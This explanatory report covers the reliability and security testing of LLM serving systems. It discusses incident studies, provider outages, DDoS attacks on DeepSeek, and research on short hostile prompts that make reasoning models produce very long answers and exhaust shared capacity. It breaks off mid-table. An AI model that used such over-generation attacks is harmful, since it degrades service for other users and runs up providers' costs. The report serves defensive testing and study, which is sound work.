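# Security testing and the reliability of large language model services

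## What does an LLM service need in order to be reliable, and what is security testing?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next and adding one piece. An LLM service is a model together with the software, hardware and interfaces through which people or other programs use it. Examples include a public chatbot and a connection through which an insurer's software sends claim letters to a model for sorting. Users notice two kinds of failure in these services. The service may be slow or not respond at all, or it may respond promptly with answers that are wrong, garbled or erratic in ways that nobody intended.

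Reliability engineers and security testers both work to prevent such failures. Reliability engineers try to keep a service working through hardware faults, bad updates and surges in demand. Security testers review the system, or attack it with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses that a hostile person could exploit. Their work overlaps because a flaw that lets an attacker stop a service may also let an ordinary customer stop it by accident.

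### The path of a request

When a customer's program asks an LLM service to summarize a long contract, the request passes through several systems. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes the route at Microsoft. An API gateway, the service's entry point for other programs, receives the request. A load balancer then sends it to one of several groups of machines, based on regular health checks and the free capacity of their GPUs, the processors that run the models. There the request reaches an inference engine, the software that loads the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and runs requests through the model. A separate layer, the control plane, distributes the settings for all these parts, so a wrong setting can disable working machines.

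The inside of an engine matters most for what follows. Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, traces a request through vLLM, an open-source inference engine, as its code stood in August 2025. The engine first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words with a number for each. It notes the arrival time and puts the request in a waiting queue. From then on it runs a loop, and each turn of the loop has three stages:

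1. The scheduler selects the requests that will take part in this step.
2. The model runs once over all of them and computes, for each request, a probability for every token that could come next. The engine then picks one token per request, a step known as sampling.
3. The engine appends the new token to the request, turns it back into text and checks whether the answer is complete.

An answer ends when the model produces a special end-of-text token, when the text matches a stopping phrase that the customer specified, or when it reaches a length limit. Many services send each token as it is produced, which is why chatbot answers appear a little at a time. On the strictest sampling setting, the engine always takes the most probable token, but on looser settings it draws at random from the likely ones, so the same question can yield different answers.

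### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Engines process a request in two phases. In the prefill phase, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together and produces the first token of the answer. In the decode phase, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic, and one long prompt can saturate a GPU by itself, according to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026). Decode requires little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic, because the GPU must read the model's weights again for every step.

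*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform over twelve months. The time to first token (TTFT), the delay before the answer begins, grew mainly with the length of the prompt. The total duration grew with the length of the answer and hardly depended on the prompt. The paper's totals imply averages of roughly 5,800 input tokens and 410 output tokens per request, and over the year inputs became longer and outputs shorter. A platform that had enough capacity a year ago may therefore now have too little for processing prompts, even if the number of requests has not changed.

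While it processes a token, the model computes intermediate results, called keys and values, that it will need for every later token. The engine stores them in GPU memory so that it need not compute them again. This store is the KV cache. vLLM divides it into blocks that hold 16 tokens each by default, so a prompt of 17 tokens takes two blocks. Gordic gives the size of a block, for one layer of a standard model, as

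2 × 16 × (number of key-value heads) × (head size) × (bytes per number),

where the 2 stands for keys and values, and the heads are parallel parts of the layer. For an imaginary model with 8 heads of size 128, 2 bytes per number and 60 layers, that makes 64 kilobytes per layer and almost 4 megabytes for every 16 tokens. Long documents add up quickly: according to *Vesta* (2026), a single request of 64,000 tokens fills 10 gigabytes of cache on the model Hy3.

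The engine cannot reserve exactly the right amount of memory in advance, because the cache grows with each token and nobody knows how long an answer will be until it ends (*Beyond Binary Priorities*, 2026). If the blocks run out in the middle of a step, vLLM evicts the newest request from the running group, frees its memory and later recomputes its cache (*Astrolabe*, 2025). A scheduler may also hold back new requests until memory is free (Wang, Fan and colleagues, *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, 2026). In either case, the customer sees a pause but no error.

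### Continuous batching

Since the GPU reads all the weights at every decode step, it is more efficient to produce a token for many requests at once. Early systems used fixed batches, admitting a group of requests and waiting for all of them to finish before taking more. *GAUSS* (2026), a paper on simulating LLM services, describes how this wasted capacity, because when short answers finished early, their places stayed empty until the longest answer was done. To avoid this, a system called Orca introduced continuous batching, in which requests join and leave the running batch after every token step. Operators still cap the batch size, partly to avoid running out of memory.

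A long prompt can delay the other requests in its batch while the model processes it. Many engines therefore use chunked prefill, which splits the prompt into pieces and processes each piece alongside the decode steps of other requests. Engines can also reuse cache blocks when two requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot. This prefix caching shortens the wait for the first token, especially for long prompts, but it complicates load balancing. Nixon and colleagues found that sending related requests to the same machine makes reuse more likely but spreads the load less evenly.

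These arrangements are economical because unrelated customers share the same processor, memory and scheduler at each step. As a result, a fault or one customer's unusual request can affect other customers whose own requests were ordinary.

### How engineers put a number on reliability

Reliability is how consistently a service does its job at the speed and quality that users expect. Availability, a narrower and more easily measured part of reliability, is the share of time, or of valid requests, for which the service responds successfully. Engineers set a service level objective (SLO), a numerical target such as 99.9% availability in a month. The error budget is the amount of failure that the target allows. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of the company's handbook for reliability engineers, defines it as 100% minus the SLO.

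A service with a 99.9% availability target can be down for about 43 of the 43,200 minutes in 30 days. A 99.99% target allows a little over four minutes, which is barely enough time for an engineer to start responding.

Large services are seldom down everywhere at once, so Google prefers to measure availability by the share of requests that succeed. With a target of 99.9%, a service that receives 3 million requests in four weeks has an error budget of 3,000 failed requests, and one outage that fails 1,500 uses up half of it. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that developers may release new versions as long as some of the budget remains. When it is gone, releases stop and developers work on testing and repair instead. A target of 100% would leave no budget and therefore allow no changes. Limiting releases makes sense because, in Google's experience, change is the leading cause of outages.

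An LLM service needs separate targets for response time. Google advises setting several thresholds, such as 90% of requests finishing within 100 milliseconds and 99% within 400, because a good average can hide a minority of very slow requests. For an LLM service, separate limits on the time to first token and the time between tokens are more informative than a single limit on total time, since long answers take longer than short ones even when everything works.

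### Why a service without errors can still be unreliable

In Google's worked example, a request counts as failed only if the server returns a status code in the 500s, which indicates a server error. That rule is sensible for a mobile game's leaderboard, but an LLM service can return a success code along with a fluent, confident and false summary of a contract. The availability chart would stay at 100% through a week of such answers. Engineers use the term "silent degradation" for a drop in quality that produces no error message.

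Answers can also vary without any fault in the service. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph. It arranged the questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The paper also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly on four tries each. The same five models averaged 85.8%, so in about one group in seven at least one of the sixteen answers would be wrong.

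That is better than if the mistakes were random, in which case a model with 97% accuracy would get all sixteen answers right only about 61% of the time. The mistakes must therefore cluster on particular questions, which testers can find and keep as tests. The figures do not measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. They also did not measure the stability of the serving systems. A customer who receives a wrong answer usually cannot tell whether the model or the serving system is at fault.

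In its handbook, Google suggests measuring correctness by feeding the system inputs with known answers and counting how many outputs are right. This works well for a leaderboard, but a summary has many acceptable forms, so a person or another program has to judge each one. Some wrong outputs are worse than an outage. If an address book shows one user's private contacts to another, for example, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers look for the cause.

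### Accidents and adversaries

Reliability engineers plan for accidental faults, while security testers plan for a person who looks for the worst case, tries to cause it, and tries another approach if the first fails. In *Understanding Adversaries*, Adkins and Huska illustrate the difference with the 1986 hunt for an intruder who was stealing government secrets and a 2012 power failure at a Google data centre in Belgium, which began when a cat damaged the power supply.

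The symptoms can nevertheless be identical. In *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Adkins, Beyer and colleagues (2020) describe how a Google department emailed thousands of employees in 2012 to say that the WiFi password on the company's buses had changed. So many employees tried to look up the new password at once that they overwhelmed the internal password manager. The load balancer then sent the traffic to the backup copy, which failed in the same way. A deliberate flood of requests, which is a form of denial-of-service attack, would have looked much the same to the engineer on call.

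For this reason, security specialists have long counted availability among their three main aims. The other two are confidentiality, so that only authorized people can read the data, and integrity, so that nobody can alter data or systems without authorization. An LLM service can fail on any of the three, by leaking one customer's prompt to another, running with tampered weights, or ceasing to respond.

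### The methods of testing

A security audit is a structured review of a system's design, code, configuration and operation against its security requirements. Auditors do not have to attack the system. They list the weaknesses they find, usually in order of severity, and suggest repairs.

In a penetration test, by contrast, the testers do attack, with permission and within an agreed scope such as one product or network. They try to find and exploit as many vulnerabilities as they can, typically over several days, according to Adkins, Vesuna and colleagues in *Understanding Roles and Responsibilities*. The test produces a set of weaknesses with evidence that an attacker could use them.

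A red team starts with a goal, such as stealing customer records, and may take almost any route to it over several weeks. The owners learn whether the team succeeded, how, and whether the defenders noticed. Adkins and colleagues advise red teams to simulate outages rather than disrupt live services, so these exercises seldom show what a real overload would do. For language models, red teaming also means having people or programs try to make the model produce answers or take actions that its developers meant to prevent.

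In fuzzing, a program automatically generates large numbers of random or distorted inputs, sends them to the software under test and watches for crashes, hangs and other failures. Developers can replay the inputs that caused trouble until they understand the fault. An input that crashes a server does so whether an attacker or an ordinary user sends it, so fuzzing is useful for both security and reliability. O'Reilly's *Testing Code* recommends it for both purposes.

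Reliability engineers have their own tests. A load test measures how a service performs with, say, 10, 100 or 1,000 simultaneous users, and a stress test raises the load until something breaks. In fault injection, also known as chaos engineering, engineers disable a component, such as a server or a network link, to see whether the rest of the system keeps working.

A canary release installs a new version on a small share of the servers first, and on the rest only if nothing unusual happens. Google's *Testing for Reliability* warns that canary releases do not always catch new faults, because the new version handles only the requests that happen to arrive during the trial.

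## What interrupts LLM services, and how often is it an attack?

Most of the interruptions that providers have publicly explained came from overload, failing machines or mistakes in the provider's own settings. Attackers have also struck LLM services, in two well-known cases during disruptions that lasted a day or more. It is hard to say how often attacks cause interruptions, because the studies that count incidents do not record whether they were deliberate.

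### Three months of serious incidents at Microsoft

The most detailed figures come from Ranganathan and colleagues, who studied failures in Microsoft's serving system. They examined all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025, using tickets, logs and postmortems, the reviews that engineers write after a failure. Microsoft grades incidents from 0, the most critical, to 4. Of these incidents, 129 were grade 2 and 27 were grade 2.5, an internal label for incidents that did as much harm as grade 2 but that engineers resolved during business hours. None were grade 0 or 1. About 96% affected a single endpoint, the address at which customers reach one deployment of a model. The figures therefore describe frequent local failures rather than rare outages of the whole service.

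To label the incidents, two people first sorted about a fifth of them with a draft rulebook, compared their answers and revised the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. When the team relabelled a random sample of 31, the new labels matched the old ones about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after accounting for chance, was 0.89, where 1 is perfect, though with so small a sample the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.75. The engineers gave each incident exactly one cause. If several had contributed, they chose the one that came first in the incident summary, so the totals don't show which failures needed two things to go wrong at once.

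| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Share of all | Most frequent problems within the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 | 60% | Timeouts (40%), resource exhaustion (29%), crashes (12%) |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Wrong deployment templates (26%), bad machines (19%), broken communication between machines (18%) |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Missing or wrong request headers (81%), invalid outputs (19%) |
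| Operations | 6 | 4% | Trouble while releasing a new version (33%) |

Timeouts and resource exhaustion together account for about 65 of the 156 incidents, or roughly four in ten. A timeout occurs when one part of a system stops waiting for another after a fixed period. LLM services are prone to timeouts because a long answer can take a long time even when nothing is wrong. In one of the paper's cases, the front end returned timeout errors to customers for long requests that the engine behind it went on to complete on the GPUs. Resource exhaustion means an engine has run out of something it needs, such as memory.

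Microsoft's engineers reduced these timeouts by keeping connections active, for example by streaming tokens to the customer as the engine produced them. For one selected customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. Ranganathan and colleagues treat this before-and-after comparison as only suggestive. They report similar improvements for other customers but give no figures.

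Automatic alerts caught 115 of the 156 incidents before a customer reported them. They missed the other 41 partly because some endpoints had so little traffic that a few failures did not trigger an alert, and partly because engineers had set the alert thresholds too loosely. Nearly three-quarters of all the incidents appeared as server errors with status code 500, and only about five as invalid outputs. Such a record is likely to miss silent degradation, such as the quality bugs that Anthropic found in its Claude models in 2025.

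In 75 cases, almost half, the engineers only watched until the problem passed. They applied a hotfix, an urgent change to code or settings, in 44 cases. They added capacity in 15, restarted machines in 14, redirected traffic in seven and deleted a faulty deployment in one. A quarter of the incidents in April lasted longer than about 32 hours from onset to mitigation, and a quarter of those in May lasted longer than about 49 hours, which the paper attributes to the effort of manual repairs. These times don't show how many requests failed while a problem persisted.

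The service also became slightly slower as it became busier. Between April and June, the number of tokens it generated grew by about 27%, and the time within which three-quarters of requests received their first token rose from 0.21 to 0.27 seconds. Few users would notice the difference, but it may be an early sign that the engines were approaching their limits.

### When ordinary traffic looks like an attack

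Microsoft's four categories describe where a failure arose, not whether someone caused it deliberately. If an attacker had filled a server's memory with memory-intensive requests, the engineers would have labelled the incident "resource exhaustion", just as they would have if the requests came from a customer who had just launched a popular product. The 156 incidents might therefore include many attacks or none.

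One of the paper's case studies shows how little one can infer from the symptoms. Bursts of traffic reached models that process images and models that reason in several steps. The containers running the models and the image encoders, which convert pictures into a form the model can use, ran out of capacity, and the KV cache came under pressure. Some requests also used unusually high sampling settings. Customers received timeouts, server errors and status code 429 ("too many requests").

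Ranganathan and colleagues mention no attacker in this case, but the engineers responded much as they would have to a denial-of-service attack. They capped the tokens and requests queued at the load balancer, restricted the sampling settings and limited how much each client could send. They also adjusted the batches and the number of copies of each model. Availability then stabilized.

Engineers on call can make all these repairs without knowing who sent the traffic or why. Intent matters afterwards, because a customer with a badly chosen setting will probably correct it when asked, whereas an attacker will look for a way around the new limit. Some attacks are easy to recognize, such as a flood of meaningless network packets from thousands of hijacked machines. Well-formed requests from registered accounts are much harder to classify, and laboratory experiments have shown that a small number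 of them can slow a shared server.

### An earlier Microsoft study, and the view from users' own machines

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) provide a longer but less transparent record in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents connected with generative AI from Microsoft's incident database, covering June 2020 to February 2024. They then sorted by hand the high-severity incidents that had a detailed explanation and were not false alarms. Company policy prevented them from publishing how many there were.

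In this smaller set, infrastructure problems caused 27.2% of the incidents, configuration problems 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, incorrect use by customers 14.1% and operator mistakes 12.7%. The main symptom was a slow or failing service in about half of the incidents, a failed deployment in 35.7% and invalid results in 14.5%. The invalid results included content filters that let through harmful text or blocked harmless requests.

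People, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents in the larger collection, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. False alarms were also more common for AI services (11.0% against 3.8%), and incidents took about 1.7 times as long to resolve on average. Chen and colleagues attribute some of this to the immaturity of the AI services, 45.9% of which were still in development or preview. Many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of cloud service and could not easily detect incoherent text.

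Engineers also tended to restore service without immediately fixing the underlying fault. Bugs caused more than a fifth of the serious incidents, but code changes resolved only 7.6%. Undoing a recent change or adjusting a setting was usually faster. That is sensible during an outage, but it can leave a flaw that another customer or an attacker may trigger again.

Apart from the missing totals, the study's main weakness is that it ends before most of the current models and serving software existed. The reported agreement between the two labellers, with kappa values between 0.89 and 0.93, is also somewhat inflated, because they did several rounds of labelling and published the one in which they agreed most.

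The inference engine accounts for 60% of the incidents in one Microsoft study and does not appear as a cause in the other, and much of this difference comes from how the studies label incidents. Ranganathan and colleagues count a timeout as an engine failure, while Chen and colleagues treat slowness as a symptom and look for its cause, such as a worn-out GPU or a wrong setting. The older study also covers fine-tuning services, in which customers train a model further on their own data. The 60% figure is therefore better evidence of where problems appeared than of what ultimately caused them.

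People who run a model on their own computers have different problems. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, studied reports that users of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had posted on GitHub, a site where developers share code and discuss faults. They started with 5,302 reports from before 23 April 2025, selected the 2,176 that contained words such as "error" or "crash", and read those to identify 705 confirmed failures. Two people labelled each failure, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was above 0.92.

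About 61% of these failures were crashes, 34% were wrong or meaningless outputs, and 5% were programs that froze or ran too slowly. The user's hardware and surrounding software caused the most failures, about 45%. One incompatible version of a software library was often enough to cause a failure. In one case a model ran six or seven times slower inside a software container than directly on the same machine, because the container included a faulty library. Users' own settings and programming mistakes caused another quarter of the failures, and bugs in the model's code or text processing caused 14%.

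These percentages do not measure how often each problem interrupts a commercial service. Many of the users never got a service running, and 150 of the 705 failures occurred during fine-tuning. Qwen accounted for 449 of the failures. Users also report only problems they notice and cannot easily solve. Yu and colleagues argue that their results are still relevant to commercial services, which use similar GPUs and inference engines. This is plausible for bugs in the engines, but less so for installation problems, which a provider's engineers would normally solve before customers used the service.

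Neither of these two studies has a category for hostile activity either.

### Configuration changes at OpenAI

Providers' published accounts of outages cover fewer cases but give the sequence of events. On July 14, 2026, some users could not open ChatGPT on the web, sign in or start a conversation for about 40 minutes. According to OpenAI (2026), a change to routing settings had sent a much larger share of web traffic than intended to a small part of the available server capacity. Those servers became overloaded, and requests failed or timed out. Engineers reversed the change at 5:18 p.m. Pacific time, and the service had recovered by 5:19.

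The traffic was in the wrong place. Nothing in this account suggests that the total number of users was unusual or that OpenAI was short of servers overall. For a user locked out the whole time, the outage would have used up almost all the downtime that a 99.9% target allows in a month. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had not stopped the change. It promised to limit how much traffic staff can move at once during a staged release, and to add previews and confirmation prompts for risky routing changes.

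The outage of July 25 involved two separate faults. According to OpenAI (2026), an update contained routing changes incompatible with the version of an internal service then in use. That service could no longer fetch essential user data, so sign-ins and other requests failed across ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and the API that other companies' software uses to reach the models. Engineers undid the update after about 51 minutes.

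Engineers also tried to block the update from returning, but the block failed because of a bug in the deployment system. About an hour and a half later, an automatic process reinstalled the faulty configuration. The second disruption lasted 34 minutes, until engineers repeated the rollback and applied the block correctly. OpenAI later fixed the bug and said it would check new configurations against the service versions that had to run them.

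The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted that outage as the company's fourth incident in four days. According to OpenAI (2026), one of the others, on July 23, started with a failure during network maintenance at a supplier, whose automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks then caused a second wave of disruption.

OpenAI had experienced similar configuration failures before. On November 8, 2024, a change to load-balancing settings exposed a hidden bug that made the servers use more and more memory until all of them crashed (OpenAI, *ChatGPT currently unavailable*, 2024). In July 2025, an invalid value in the settings of a core service prevented new servers from starting properly, and a small share of users saw errors for about 55 minutes (OpenAI, *Elevated Error Rate on ChatGPT*, 2025).

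An error message can also mislead customers. According to OpenAI (2026), Codex wrongly rejected requests with code 429 during an incident on June 2, 2026. A developer who received that code would naturally have concluded that her own program was sending too many requests.

These cases fit Google's experience that change is the leading cause of outages. But they are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate what fraction of OpenAI's interruptions began with a configuration change. An outage with a clear technical cause and a completed repair is probably easier to write about than one that engineers never fully understood or one involving an attacker who is still active.

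### Three services fail on the same morning

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours of each other. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that individual chatbots often went down but that it was unusual for all three to be down at once. The timing invited speculation about a common cause, perhaps a coordinated attack.

Grok went down first, at 6:30 a.m. Pacific time, and stayed down for about three and a half hours, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Its developer, SpaceXAI, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologized to the "compute partners" it affected. The company did not say what caused the outage or who those partners were.

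Anthropic reported errors across several Claude models that morning and later blamed an infrastructure problem, whose effects ended by 9:16 a.m. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that OpenAI described a routing error that began at around 7:43 a.m. and said it corrected the error at around 8:17 a.m. ChatGPT and Codex then had another period of errors. In its closing notice, OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex from a phone might have to pair the device again.

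The failures of Grok and Claude could plausibly be connected. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Colossus 1 is in Memphis, so Anthropic could have been one of the partners mentioned in the apology. But it also uses computing infrastructure from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, and did not say in its public explanation where the fault occurred.

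The evidence for a link to ChatGPT is weaker. Some users suggested that people who had lost Grok and Claude moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing allows this, since OpenAI's trouble started more than an hour after Grok's. But OpenAI attributed the problem to a routing error, which can overload servers without any increase in users, as it did on July 14. A surge might have exposed or worsened the fault, but there is no public evidence that it did.

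No common cause has been publicly confirmed. Xinhua reported this a day after the outages, and the companies' explanations are not enough to establish one. They also contain no evidence of an attack, although an attack could have caused the undisclosed fault at a data centre. If Claude did depend on Memphis that morning, a customer who kept Grok as a backup would have lost both services at once.

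### Proven and suspected attacks

To show that an attack interrupted a service, investigators need evidence that a hostile act occurred and that it, rather than something else happening at the time, caused the failure. Public reports often provide only part of this evidence.

The clearest case in the incident studies is an anonymous one from Microsoft. Chen and colleagues describe a "malicious user" who got around the limit on batch size for an image model. Engineers identified and blocked the user, turned on a check of each request's batch size and enforced a firm maximum. The operator knew who was responsible and which limit had failed. The user may have wanted to disrupt the service or merely to get more from it than the rules allowed.

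The same paper mentions other cases in which a single user's request consumed so many background resources that it overloaded the service. Microsoft's engineers temporarily limited how often that user could send requests. The paper does not call the user malicious, though an attack could have had the same effect on other users.

The best-known suspected attack on ChatGPT took place in November 2023. The log in OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023) begins at 12:03 p.m. Pacific time on November 8. Engineers announced a fix 38 minutes later, but the service kept failing intermittently. OpenAI first mentioned "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack" almost eight hours after the first notice. In a DDoS (distributed denial of service) attack, many machines send traffic at once. OpenAI declared the incident over after just over 25 hours.

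OpenAI said only that the traffic resembled an attack, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Suggests Cyber-Attackers Behind Persistent ChatGPT Outage* likewise called an attack a potential cause. High demand was another explanation for at least some of the instability. The company had just introduced new features, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said people were using them far more than expected, according to The Decoder's *DDoS attack hits ChatGPT and OpenAI's API* (2023). He predicted more instability in the short term. Hostile traffic and genuine demand may well have arrived together, and the log does not show how much each contributed.

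DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had a similar problem in January 2025, but with better evidence of an attack. Its chatbot had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. On January 27 the company restricted new registrations and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks". It did not answer questions about the source of the attacks, according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. The disruption lasted several days.

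TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025) reported that NSFOCUS, an outside security company, detected three waves of DDoS attacks against an address linked to DeepSeek, one on each day from January 25 to 27. NSFOCUS published *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) on January 31.

XLab, a second group of researchers, traced the attacks on DeepSeek back to January 3 or 4. It said the methods became more effective on January 27 and 28, when they affected registration. It also found many attempts to guess passwords by trying one after another. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported these findings in *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up*.

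The observations of NSFOCUS and XLab make it unlikely that DeepSeek invented the attacks, but how much the attacks contributed to the outage is uncertain. Ilia Kolochenko, the head of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media UK that DeepSeek might have been unable to handle its legitimate users and have presented the failure as a cyberattack. The observations do not show that the service would have coped with its new popularity without the attacks. Separating the effects of the attacks from those of legitimate demand would require DeepSeek's traffic records, including how many valid requests it received and how much capacity it had.

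Other attackers want to use or control a service rather than stop it. A thief who gets the key to a company's account with a model provider can send requests at the company's expense. This may interrupt the company's own work if the thief uses up its spending limit or staff have to cancel the key, even though the provider's systems are working normally.

In two cases from spring 2026, attackers targeted the software around the models. In March, they compromised releases of LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets other software send requests to many providers through one interface. Such programs attract attackers because they usually hold the keys to several paid accounts. In April, attackers began exploiting a flaw in LMDeploy, an inference engine, within about half a day of the public security advisory, so waiting even a few days to install the fix left servers exposed. Neither attack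 is in itself evidence that a service was interrupted, so these cases don't help much in estimating how often attackers cause outages.

### How many interruptions could security testing have prevented?

We can't reliably calculate from these sources what percentage of incidents testing might have caught, but the 156 incidents at Microsoft allow a rough upper estimate. Sending every engine heavy, awkward and malformed requests before customers did might have exposed weaknesses behind the timeouts, resource exhaustion, crashes, memory leaks and KV-cache errors. Those problems make up about 87% of the engine failures, or roughly 82 incidents. A review of configurations might have caught the wrong headers and deployment templates, which account for about 28 more. Together, these are about 70% of the total.

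The true figure is almost certainly lower. Some timeouts must have occurred because there were too few GPUs to meet demand or because the front end stopped waiting too soon, and an attempt to break into the system might not reveal either problem. Almost half the incidents ended without any repair, which suggests temporary conditions that testers might not have reproduced. A security auditor could also ignore a malformed header if it offered no advantage to an attacker. Microsoft reduced the problem of malformed headers with an automatic check before each release, which costs less than a security audit.

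There is no equivalent way to set a useful lower limit, because the published categories are compatible with the possibility that security testing would have prevented hardly any of the incidents. Security testing could still be useful even if few of the incidents were attacks, since the flaws that attackers exploit can also cause accidents.

Before the July 14 outage, an auditor at OpenAI could have asked how much traffic one employee, or an intruder with that employee's account, could move in a single step. The lack of an adequate limit would have been both a security weakness and a reliability weakness. A tester who tried to install a blocked configuration might have discovered the bug that prolonged the July 25 outage. But the incompatibility that started that outage depended on which versions were running at the time, so an audit a few months earlier could not have found it.

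The attacks also differ in how much testing could have helped. Penetration testing is well suited to finding flaws like Microsoft's bypassed batch limit, because a tester can try to exceed the limit and see whether the server refuses. A test can show whether filters and emergency procedures work against a large flood of traffic, such as the ones that hit DeepSeek, but the service still needs enough capacity and a network supplier that can absorb the flood. Testing an earlier version of LiteLLM would not have detected a malicious release published afterwards. Operators of LMDeploy needed to learn of the flaw and install the fix within hours, or to have already blocked attackers' access to the engine.

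A provider could produce a much better estimate from its own records. For each incident, it would need to note whether the traffic was hostile, accidental or of unknown origin, and then try to reproduce the failure with the tests available before it happened. The three incident studies include neither this classification of traffic nor the results of such tests.

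## Can a few expensive requests slow the service for everyone?

A few requests can slow the service for everyone, mainly by filling the KV cache, the memory that all users share. Continuous batching does very well at keeping long requests from delaying short ones while the cache has room, but once it is full, an ordinary user can wait minutes for a response. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers sent the hostile requests themselves.

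### What a request costs and who pays for it

Two short questions can look almost identical to a web server and differ enormously in cost. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, may need a few hundred tokens to name the capital of Peru and 20,000 to solve a logic puzzle of the same length. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate what the provider spends on a request as

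cost ≈ κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens),

where κ is the average cost of one token in processor time, memory and energy. The formula is crude. Generated tokens generally cost more than input tokens, because the GPU produces them one at a time. A token late in a long answer also costs more than an early one, because the engine has to read a longer cache to produce it.

The sender sets the number of input tokens, but nobody knows the other two numbers until the model has finished. Senders pay more for a costlier request only if they are billed by the token. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, so the provider bears the cost of whatever the subscriber asks. If a shop puts a chatbot on its website and pays a model provider by the token, the shop pays for whatever strangers type.

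The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks common software risks, calls the resulting weakness Unbounded Consumption. According to OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an application has this weakness when users can run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", an inference being one run of the model. Sauter explains in *Beyond DoS* that this category replaced a narrower one from OWASP's 2023 list, Model Denial of Service. The older entry, *LLM04*, mentioned high costs as a possible side effect of an attack that made the service worse for its users. The 2025 entry treats cost as a harm in itself and calls an attack that runs up a bill "denial of wallet". It also covers copying a model by collecting large numbers of its answers.

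Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth in the 2026 edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security vendor Invicti, attributes the rise to a new emphasis on requests that cost the attacker almost nothing and the provider a great deal. The ranking is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen, because three-quarters of its weight comes from a vote among practitioners and only a quarter from recorded incidents.

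In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues described "sponge examples", inputs chosen to make a neural network use as much time or energy as possible. Models that generate text are good targets because the length of the answer depends on the input. Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) cite this earlier work in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*. The stronger of their two attack methods made a small model, Phi-3, write on average 2.7 times as many tokens as fit in its context window, the longest text it can take into account. In 46% of the trials, the model stopped only because it reached the experiment's token limit.

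### A cost ratio of sixteen to one

Liu and colleagues measured how far short hostile requests could prolong the answers of ten models. They tested seven open models, five of which were reasoning models, and three commercial reasoning models from the second half of 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro). The most effective set of requests averaged 180 tokens, roughly a long paragraph, and drew answers that averaged 18,759 tokens, including the reasoning. OWASP's first recommendation, limiting input size, would not have stopped such short requests.

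The effect ranged from 2,689 tokens on Kimi-K2 to 30,924 on MiniMax-M2. On GPT-5, the reasoning grew from about 1,200 tokens for simple factual questions to 6,700, and on Gemini 3 Pro it grew from 700 to 20,600. The figures for these commercial models are less certain, because Liu and colleagues sent them only a tenth as many requests to avoid burdening real services.

The ten models produced an average of 1,158 tokens per question on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. Hostile requests produced 16.2 times as many tokens as these easy, ordinary ones. The difference was smaller for hard ordinary requests. The models produced an average of 11,926 tokens per problem from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, so hostile requests produced only about 1.6 times as many.

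To estimate the effect on other users, Liu and colleagues simulated a small service on a machine with eight GPUs. They mixed SimpleQA questions with hostile requests and measured how much computing time each type used. When 10% of the requests were hostile and answers could run to 32,768 tokens, the hostile requests used 64.3% of the computing time.

One can work backwards from this to the cost of a single request. If a fraction *p* of requests is hostile and each costs *r* times as much as an ordinary one, then

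hostile share of computing time = *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.1 and a share of 0.643, *r* is 16.2, which matches the token ratio. The simulation also included lower caps on answer length, which allow a further check. The fourth column below shows the expected token ratio if every hostile answer ran to the cap or to 18,759 tokens, whichever is smaller.

| Longest answer allowed (tokens) | Hostile share of computing time | Implied cost ratio | Expected token ratio | Fall in ordinary requests served |
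|---|---|---|---|---|
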